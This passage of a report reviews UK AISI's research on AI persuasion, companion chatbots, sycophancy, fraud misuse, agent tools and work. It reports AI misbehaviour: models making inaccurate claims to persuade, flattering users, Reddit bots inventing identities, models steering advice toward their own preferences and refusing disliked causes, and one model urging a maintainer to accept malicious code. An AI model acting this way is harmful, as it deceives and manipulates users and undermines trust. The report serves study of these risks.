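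They also used two methods to train models specifically to persuade. One trained a model to imitate conversations drawn from the 9,000 most persuasive in the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift somebody's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. Some models were trained with neither method, some with one, and some with both, so the researchers could measure each method's effect separately.

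To test prompting, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. A basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use facts and evidence, stories, or arguments based on the listener's own values ("moral reframing"). The researchers also gave some models personal information, such as the participant's starting opinion and reasons for holding it, and in some versions their age, gender and political party.

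| Comparison | Added shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training, all models | 1.6 |
| The same, only open models with identical conversational training | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
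| Asking for facts and evidence, against the basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models are more persuasive, but differences in training can easily matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in the later stages of their training. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times more of it to match the newer version's gain through scale alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was thought to be considerably larger.

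The most worrying result for security is probably that the reward model worked well with open models. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their 12 drafts were too similar for the reward model to find a much better one.

The small effect of personal information is more reassuring. None of the study's methods for tailoring political messages to individuals added more than one point, although politicians and journalists have worried about this "microtargeting" for years. But the models knew only a few facts about each participant, and a company that holds years of somebody's private conversations might be able to do more.

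### Facts, and whether they are true

The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points on average, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about a person's experiences and listens without judging.

The researchers therefore counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 when instructed to use evidence and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims, so the association may not be causal. Asking for evidence may also improve an argument in other ways, such as by making it better organised.

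Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using AI and professional fact-checkers. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* warns against concluding from this that falsehoods persuade better than facts. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of good ones. If asked for 25 facts in favour of nationalising the railways, it might produce 15 accurate ones and then start to exaggerate or invent.

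An experiment from outside the institutes suggests that developers can limit how much AI increases belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A later correction could also reverse the increase in belief.

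A developer can build these safeguards into its own chatbot, but someone running an open model on a laptop can leave them out. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that such a model can be about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

### AI against people who persuade for a living

AISI's next big study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human experts in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whose minds the persuaders tried to change. The AI persuaders included several versions of Claude and GPT, as well as Grok and Gemini. On political issues, they used the fact-heavy approach from the *Science* study. Participants chatted by text and did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something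 non-political.

The researchers first held a tournament to find unusually persuasive amateurs. Forecasting tournaments have identified "superforecasters" who consistently beat their peers, and some people might be similarly good at persuasion. Over three weeks and four knockout rounds, 1,154 people recruited online held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of participants. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI, and 87 did.

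They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which ten issues to argue about and had about eight hours of paid research time. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had around 10,000 conversations with the public and were paid £140 an hour. Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could all win prizes of up to £1,000.

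| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters is based on the AI in the same experiment, which did slightly better than AI's average across all the political experiments. Selection and expertise clearly helped people, but AI beat every group. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, the best individual, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments.

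Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions intended to close the gap. The idea came from chess and other board games, where people have improved by studying machines that beat them. A tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations, see how far each had shifted the other person's opinion, and ask what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

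### At human speed and length

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To see whether speed and length explained the AI's advantage, the researchers made it write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying.

The delay was easy to impose, but models follow word limits only loosely. Some consistently wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore adjusted the limit every day with this formula:

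target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose the debaters averaged 50 words, and the AI had averaged 60 by the halfway point. The new target would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 40 words. If the AI met this target in the second half, its overall average would be 50.

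Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell less sharply. This fits the theory that AI's advantage comes from supplying more information.

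The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also does little to support the idea that people are naturally more persuasive, because even at human pace the AI matched champion debaters who had done about 16 hours of paid preparation.

Accuracy was again a problem. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the choice of model matters a good deal. If listeners can't filter out false claims, preventing them is mostly up to the people who build and run the systems.

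### Real money, and ten months later

A survey slider is a weak measure of what people will do. In earlier research, the team had found that a conversation's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

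Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, described Claude as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but these figures give a ratio of 3.2. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is much better established.

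In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reasonably argues that the researchers overstate this result, since giving away part of a £1 bonus may be quite unlike an ordinary decision to donate. The canvassers also had to persuade strangers in writing, where a friendly face or a good voice couldn't help them. A doctor or an old friend might do better against AI than a professional stranger does.

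In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the political experiments, 2,782 people responded, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

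The *Science* study had been more worrying on this point, because 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The later study used different models and issues, but together the two suggest that more than half of the effect disappears within a month and most of the rest over the following months. A shift of 2 points almost a year after a 15-minute chat is still surprising. Neither study shows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which is a more important question.

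### Companions, advice and flattery

People can talk to a companion chatbot every day, so studying a single conversation is a poor way to measure its influence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers had people chat with an AI in 20 daily sessions and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship with them.

The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot sought closeness with a steering vector, a set of numbers that represents a trait inside the model. Adding the vector to the model's internal calculations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers could multiply the vector by different amounts to set the chatbot's behaviour for each participant, from avoiding closeness to seeking it intensely. They also randomly varied whether the conversations were about emotional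 or political subjects, and whether the chatbot was personalised.

Gausen reported that people became most attached to moderately eager chatbots. A trial that compared only a cold chatbot with a very needy one could have missed this, so testing a range of eagerness was valuable. A company trying to keep its customers would have no reason to build the neediest possible companion, so the most effective design may not look alarming.

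*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that personalisation, which here meant giving the chatbot access to earlier chats, made people see the AI more as a friend than as a tool and more inclined to believe that AI in general is conscious. It did not make the chatbot more enjoyable or measurably change people's social and emotional health. A month is a short time in which to detect damage to friendships, so the health result is limited evidence that personalisation is harmless.

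In a separate 2025 experiment, Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to an AI for 20 minutes about subjects such as health, careers or relationships. Afterwards, participants reported following its advice. Following advice is closer to real life than agreeing with a political statement, but the finding relies on self-reports. The experiment also fills one of the gaps in AISI's early test of career advice, which did not show whether anyone would act on the advice.

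*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment, builds on this research. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, knew their answers to a long questionnaire, or had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the study itself.

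In the pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model made conversations more emotional than they needed to be, and they rewrote its instructions before the main experiment. A test that scored only individual answers might have missed this.

Bad advice can also come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Akbulut and colleagues review, found that AI gives more sycophantic personal advice than people do. Receiving this advice made participants less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister may become more certain they were right and less willing to apologise.

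*Ask Don't Tell*, a paper AISI published in April 2026, found that sycophancy depends on how users phrase what they write. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound should get a franker answer than one who says the plan is brilliant. Asking instead of telling is an easy remedy, but people who want reassurance are the least likely to use it. Developers could help more by making the model respond to both phrasings in the same way.

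RealityTest, the team's June 2026 test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, covers five languages and both text and speech. Speech matters because a caller can't see an on-screen label. Honest answers would make impersonation harder but might not make AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

### Why elections don't look like the laboratory

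After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Karthik Tadepalli looked for signs that campaigns were using AI to win votes, as would be expected if it can beat professional persuaders, and found almost none (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). The best evidence he found concerns chatbots that texted voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

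An AI could be as persuasive as it was in AISI's experiments and still have almost no effect on an election, because few voters would reply to it. If a campaign texts a million voters, about 17,000 reply. Even if each of them shifted by 12.9 points, the immediate effect in the experiments, the average shift across the million would be about 0.2 points. If only 1.9 points remained months later, the average would be about 0.03 points.

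Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who did worse than the polls had predicted. But Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Advertisements are also one-way messages. In the *Science* study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, so a failed advertising campaign is weak evidence about the effect of conversations.

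The evidence on foreign propaganda supports Tadepalli's case better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, had explained the gap two months before the election. Getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening, and changing a settled view is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI can write arguments for almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, so the saving is at most about half.

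When *Science* published AISI's study, AISI wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using AI to persuade people maliciously on a large scale. It also said it was unclear whether people would choose to have such long conversations with AI outside a paid survey.

Researchers from Zurich covertly had GPT-4o write comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the AI accounts changed more minds than about 98% of real users. In an internal OpenAI test where people rated arguments, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile. Laboratory tests may therefore underestimate how persuasive AI is, partly because ethical researchers don't let it lie as freely. The Reddit accounts invented personal histories, including one as a rape victim.

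The Reddit experiment shows that AI can persuade people who are not paid volunteers, but these users had asked for arguments, so it does not show whether AI can get the attention of people who have not. Linch still concludes that AI's broad persuasive ability is somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, and gives more weight to AI's limited effect in the world than to the experiments.

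The best reply is that a popular assistant, unlike a campaign, doesn't have to interrupt people to get their attention, because its users come to it with questions and may return every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Models might also influence people unintentionally. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a Human Influence study published in August 2026, Slama, Souly and colleagues measured which organisations and other entities five leading models preferred, then had the models advise simulated users on donations. All five gave advice that matched their own preferences without being told to act on them. They also refused requests more often when these concerned things they liked less.

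Slama and colleagues used simulated users, so their study does not show that any real person gave money to a different charity. The study of British voters also suggests that ordinary chatbots can leave people better informed. But Tadepalli and Simon's argument about attention, which explains why AI has not transformed campaigning, does not apply to an assistant that people choose to consult. It is therefore much less reassuring about a slight, steady bias in a product with millions of users.

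It also does not apply to an attacker who needs to persuade only one person. AISI's December review describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a hacking exercise tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

### Who has used the findings

The clearest decision to draw on this research is AISI's own policy of not sharing transcripts of its persuasion experiments with outsiders. It withholds them partly because they often contain personal data, and partly because the *Science* study showed that records of which conversations changed people's minds can be used to train a more persuasive model. For the expert study, the researchers published their measurements, their code and 24 example conversations, but withheld the rest.

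This is a reasonable precaution, since the reward model worked best on models that anyone can download. Outside researchers can still repeat the statistical analysis, but it prevents them from reading most of the conversations to judge whether the AI was informing people, misleading them or wearing them down.

Google DeepMind used the team's studies of relationships and advice to design its own experiment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the expert study in the newsletter Import AI (2026) soon after its release, writing that "we will have to make choices about what to do with this technology". He was commenting personally and did not commit Anthropic to any particular choice.

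## 2025 to 2026: tracking how AI is used and whom it harms

The Human Influence team's experiments measure how a conversation with AI affects a volunteer, but they can't show how many people use AI in risky ways or who those people are. AISI gave the job of finding this out to its other societal team, Societal Resilience, which also assesses the risks for the government.

The team set out its plan in July 2025, in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*. The team argued that the greatest risks of a new technology usually come from how people adopt it and rarely from the technology itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar point to AISI a year earlier. The team chose four priorities, and the table shows the main work on each among the posts AISI had published by 26 October 2026.

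| Priority | What the team fears | Main published work |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance in critical decisions | Accidents or widespread failures in energy, supply chains or telecommunications | None on the list |
| Emotional dependence | Manipulation and unhealthy attachment, especially among young and vulnerable people | A survey, and a study of a companion app's outages |
| Fraud and crime | More convincing scams on a larger scale | A test of 14 language models |
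| Financial instability | Market crashes, or a sudden shortage of cash, caused by interacting AI agents | A study of 177,000 tools for AI agents |

The team also planned to watch AI's effects on jobs, public information, education, healthcare and justice, but with lower priority. It prefers risks that could cause serious harm, that current or near-future frontier models make possible, and that it thinks it can track and reduce. Choosing risks it can track is practical, but favours harms that leave a record. Downloads of a payment tool are publicly counted, for example, but when an engineer gradually stops checking an AI's advice, there is no trace until something goes wrong.

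For each risk, the team planned to map how people use AI, measure who is vulnerable, build a system to monitor changes, and test remedies. In an electricity grid's control room, for example, researchers would first find out what operators use AI for, including uses their managers haven't approved. They would then measure how often operators accept a wrong recommendation and assess whether one mistake could spread. After that, they could track the error rate from year to year and test whether a compulsory second check lowers it. So far the team has mostly published work on mapping and measurement, and no title on AISI's list describes a trial of a remedy by this team.

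### The Challenge Fund

AISI also pays outside researchers to work on these subjects. Its Challenge Fund was a £5 million programme, according to the UK government, and offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers worldwide. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists its four subjects as safeguards, control, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and societal resilience. An equal split would have given societal resilience £1.25 million, compared with up to £4 million for the earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants.

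In its July plan, the team invited researchers on societal risks to apply, but the official notice from Contracts Finder (2025) gave 1 August as the closing date. Anyone who first learned of the four priorities from the plan had at most about two weeks to write a proposal.

In its posts up to late October 2026, AISI does not announce which projects the £5 million Challenge Fund supported, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money went to societal research. AISI did name the winners of its systemic grants, and in February 2026 it announced 60 projects under a separate alignment programme, which had £27 million from AISI and its partners.

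### Emotional support

The best-known figure from AISI's societal research comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and devoted mainly to hacking, biology and loss of control. AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK, chosen to match the census, and found that 33% had used AI for what it calls "emotional purposes" in the previous year. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In the summary, AISI rounded 33% up to "over a third", although it is slightly less than a third. With a sample of this size, the true figure is probably within about 2 points of 33%.

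AISI does not print the question it asked, and its category of companionship, emotional support and social interaction is broad. The 33% could include someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a bad day at work as well as someone who talks to an AI girlfriend every night. The daily figure of 4% is therefore more useful for judging dependence. If the survey reflects the UK's roughly 55 million adults, that is more than two million people. Daily use is not necessarily harmful, and the survey did not establish how many of these people were worse off for it.

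*Large Language Models in the UK*, an Oxford survey by Enock and Margetts, found that 31% of regular users (those who use a chatbot at least weekly) turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support. This is close to AISI's 33%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because AISI's is a share of everyone it surveyed. If half of all adults were regular users, 31% of them would be about 15% of adults. AISI had not announced a newer figure on its blog by late October 2026, so it is hard to say whether emotional use has grown since its survey.

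To look for signs of dependence on AI companions, AISI counted posts in a Reddit community of about 2.5 million people who use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The community averaged about 33 posts an hour, but posting rose to more than 30 times that rate during an outage on 10 June. Many people described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities.

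An outage is a useful natural experiment because it removes the chatbot from everyone at once, without researchers having to ask anyone to give it up. But people also complain when their email or a favourite game goes down, and AISI reports no comparison with such an outage. A thousand posts an hour is about one post per hour for every 2,500 members. The posts are good evidence that some users were distressed, but they can't show what share of users would be distressed by losing access.

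The report's figure on political use is more precise than its figure on use for "emotional purposes" in the last year, because it covers a specific activity in a single week. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI calculates that this was 13% of all eligible voters. Researchers could ask the same question at the next election and compare the answers.

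### How much language models help fraudsters

Criminals hide fraud, and reports of AI-assisted scams seldom identify the model. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, therefore tested how much help a criminal could get from 14 language models. Experts in policing and policy helped them choose three scenarios: a romance scam, in which the criminal pretends to love the victim and then asks for money; a fraud in which the criminal poses as a chief executive and tells an employee to transfer funds; and identity theft.

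For each scenario, the researchers wrote fixed sequences of 12 questions covering a fraud from planning to expansion. They asked some versions with an openly criminal purpose and others with an innocent-sounding one. They also varied how skilled the criminal was, from a lone amateur to an organised group. This produced 20,088 combinations of question, model and setting.

An AI grader gave every answer two scores from 1 to 6. The first, "actionability", measured how directly a criminal could use the answer. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, and material that needed no further work 4. A 6 required a tool that could do the job almost by itself. On the second, "information access", a 2 meant the answer was about as useful as a basic web search, and a 4 meant it gave detailed guidance, including solutions to likely problems. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 as the grader after comparing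 its scores with those of human experts.

| Measure | Answers scoring 1 or 2 | Answers scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 88.5% | 5.6% |
| Information access | 67.5% | 7.5% |

Most answers would have been of little use to a criminal. Models gave more help when the purpose sounded innocent, but the average score stayed low. Neither larger nor newer models were consistently more helpful, and safeguards mattered much more than size or age. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning retrained not to refuse requests, and 22.5% of their answers scored at least 4 for actionability.

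An average across 14 models understates the danger in one way, because a criminal can choose the most helpful model. When the questions sounded innocent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers averaged 1.45 for actionability, and an uncensored Llama model's averaged 3.26. For this kind of fraud, checking each new frontier model before release would miss the model that helped most, which was small, old and free to download.

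AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, overstates this result. According to the summary, the answers that were ready to use or showed specialist insight came almost entirely from open models with weakened or removed safeguards. But if the researchers ran every version of every model equally often, the two uncensored models produced only about 6% of all answers. Even with 22.5% of their answers scoring 4 or more for actionability, they would account for only about a quarter of all the answers that scored that high. The rest would have come from models whose safeguards were still in place, though some of those safeguards may have been weak.

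Mai and colleagues tested only text, while many reported frauds involve fake images, voices or video. They used only simple methods of getting round safeguards. They relied on experts' judgement of what a search engine would find instead of comparing the models with a person using one. The study supports the claim that chatbots gave little written help to an unsophisticated fraudster in 2025, but it can't show how many people lost money because of AI.

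### Counting the tools that AI agents use

A language model by itself only produces text. To send an email or buy something, an AI agent needs a tool, a function it can call to read or change something outside the model. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 of these tools to find out what developers were preparing agents to do.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets different agents connect to the same tools. To let agents use a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, a developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools. Many developers publish these programs openly, so researchers can study them without asking an AI company for its customers' records.

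Stein collected MCP servers from GitHub, the main website for sharing software, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. The search produced 73,338 possible entries. Stein removed duplicates, entries that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, and pages that weren't servers or didn't describe their tools clearly. This left 19,388 servers from November 2024 to February 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates each checked 100 tools and agreed with Claude 81% of the time.

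| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analysing a research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency or controlling a web browser | 36.0% | 64.8% |

About a third of the tools could change things outside the model, but these tools made up about two-thirds of downloads, up from 27% in November 2024. Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

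The download shares are approximate. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offered eight tools for acting and two for reading, a thousand installations would add 8,000 to the action total and 2,000 to the perception total, even if every user only read things. Downloads also don't measure how often a tool is used, since one developer may install it repeatedly while testing it and another may install it once and use it every day.

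Private use is a bigger gap. Stein could not see tools that companies build for themselves, or most of the ready-made connections inside products such as ChatGPT. A bank's internal agents might only read customers' records, or they might also move money, and the data would include neither case. The public tools therefore show the minimum that agents can do, but not whether private agents act as often as public ones appear to.

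A comparison with Smithery gives some evidence of how far the public data lean towards programmers. Software and computing tools made up 90% of server downloads but 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, which also counts tools that people use without downloading them. Developers often try new tools early, so their habits may still give useful warning of wider use. For example, someone published an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

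Counting tools could soon reveal less about what agents do, because general-purpose tools are becoming more popular. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser tool can read the news or empty a bank account. Agents may also start to write their own tools as needed, without publishing them. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that an AI had helped write them, up from 6% in January 2025.

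### Agents in the financial system

AISI built its monitor of agent tools with the Bank of England, which wants early warning of how agents might affect payments and markets. Stein found that the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new tools handled cryptocurrency, where payments are hard to reverse. Finance also had more action tools than Stein would have expected from other high-stakes work. Medical tools tended to support less critical tasks, such as processing images rather than authorising prescriptions.

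These figures show that developers are making it easier for agents to move money, but not how much money agents move. Instability would also depend on many agents doing the same thing at the same time. If 100,000 people each had an agent watching their savings, and most of those agents ran on the same model, one alarming news story could lead them all to withdraw money within minutes. Human customers would probably react more slowly and less uniformly.

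To detect that risk, the Bank would need to know what share of transactions agents carry out and how closely their decisions match. Stein recommends measuring both but accepts that such structural risks remain mostly theoretical. The study provides little evidence about whether a crash is likely, but it is a sensible first step because a regulator can use it to decide which firms to ask for private data.

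### The missing work on overreliance

Overreliance on AI in critical decisions is the only priority for which AISI lists no dedicated work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a section on critical infrastructure, but its evidence is about financial tools for AI agents. It does not examine whether people who run power grids or telephone networks trust AI too much.

The subject is hard to study from outside. Researchers can learn almost nothing about a control room from public tools, and volunteers recruited online are poor substitutes for experienced operators. They would need access to the site, whose owners may not want its weaknesses published. AISI may therefore have done work that it has shared only within government. It had already funded outside research on the problem through its systemic grants, including the SAFEHAZ project on AI in high-hazard workplaces. Still, the team listed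 overreliance first and warned that it could lead to "catastrophic vulnerabilities", so the lack of public evidence more than a year later is a serious gap.

### A pilot study of work

The four priorities did not include jobs. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI distinguished its societal research from work on "more diffuse economic or environmental effects", but less than two months later it published a study of productivity.

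This is probably because ministers wanted the evidence. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledges that existing research did not answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. The government created an AI and Future of Work Unit partly to fill this gap, and gave it a research arm based at AISI. AISI's *AI and the future of work* (February 2026) describes an early result.

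AISI recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. It gave a randomly chosen group access to a leading language model from early 2025, while the others worked without AI. The four tasks were based on activities that are common to many occupations and require no specialist knowledge. An AI grader scored the results, and people checked some of its scores.

| Task | Score with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI |
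|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a process or surroundings | 22% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting technical specifications | 23% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explaining information to others | No clear change | 42% less | 102% more |
| Average of all four | 25% higher | No clear change | 61% more |

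The 61% gain in points per minute is the most striking result and also the least secure, because it combines higher scores with faster work. If scores rose by 25%, the group with AI must have taken about 22% less time, but the study could not distinguish that saving from chance. The measure also treats 10 points in 5 minutes as equal to 20 points in 10 minutes. That may suit routine paperwork, but an employer would rather have one good safety plan than two mediocre ones.

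The lack of a clear gain in planning is weak evidence that AI is useless for it. If each volunteer did one task, about 62 people did the planning task with AI and 62 without. By the usual standards, a comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large. The AI grader and the human graders also agreed least on the planning task. AISI suggests that AI was weaker at open-ended work, which is plausible, but it rightly calls all of these results preliminary.

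A gain in productivity doesn't show what will happen to jobs either. If staff in an insurance office can handle claims faster, the company might employ fewer of them, or it might cut its prices and take on more customers. The study also measured people working with an AI that was about a year old when the results appeared. AISI plans to add more work activities and to test how well agents do the same tasks with little human help. The test of agents would be more relevant to job losses, because it would show which tasks an employer could hand over entirely.

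### Partnerships with Microsoft and ElevenLabs

AISI did most of this research without relying on companies for data, but it could not see ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. Two partnerships in 2026 may bring its researchers closer to seeing them.

In May, AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announced research on how chatbots interact with users in "sensitive contexts", alongside work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Neither partner defines the phrase, which might cover conversations about illness, grief or suicide. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced a separate agreement with US CAISI at the same time, but described research on societal resilience only as part of the British agreement.

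Microsoft promises to apply what it learns to its products, so AISI's findings could change a chatbot without any new law. But the announcements do not specify whether AISI will receive records of real conversations, who would select them, or whether Microsoft can review the findings before publication.

The partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that makes realistic artificial voices, is more clearly defined. AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs*, from February, lists two questions: how well people can tell a human from an AI in live conversation, and how their belief about who is speaking affects their trust and behaviour. ElevenLabs says the agreement lasts three years and gives the government access to its most advanced voice models for large controlled experiments. Researchers will also study whether people reveal more information when they think they are talking to a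 person, which is directly relevant to telephone fraud.

AISI is more independent of a company when it studies the company's model than when it relies on the company's records. With a voice model, AISI can recruit its own volunteers, assign them at random and record what happens. The company could refuse to renew the agreement, but it can't easily shape the data. When AISI relies on conversation records, the company chooses which ones to supply. Suppose a chatbot company supplied only the conversations its software had flagged as distressing. Researchers could study how the chatbot responds to obvious distress, but they would miss every case the software failed to recognise, and those may be the most dangerous.

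AISI could reduce this problem by drawing its own random sample of conversations, publishing its analysis plan in advance, and disclosing any right the company has to delay or edit the results. It could also check company data against surveys of users, much as it compared downloads of agent tools with recorded uses. These precautions would not help if a company ended its cooperation after an embarrassing finding.

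As with Anthropic, the UK government is now both studying ElevenLabs' product and looking for uses for it. ElevenLabs announced the research a week after launching a service for public bodies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), published in June, extended the relationship to improving access to public services and training workers. The agreement is voluntary and, by its own terms, does not prejudice future purchasing decisions. But the minister who signed it, Kanishka Narayan, also praised the research partnership as "a vote of confidence in the UK's AI leadership".

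That does not mean the results will be biased, and it isn't obvious which result ElevenLabs would prefer. A finding that people can't tell its voices from human ones would raise concerns about fraud, but it would also be good advertising for the company.

AISI has shown that it will publish comparisons of named companies' models. Mai and colleagues named all 14 models in the fraud study, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on whose goodwill AISI depends for early access. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted scores for helping with fraud under innocent-sounding questions, so that finding was unlikely to offend Anthropic. A study that found harm to a partner's users would be a much better test of AISI's independence.

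## 2024 to 2026: impact research in other countries' institutes

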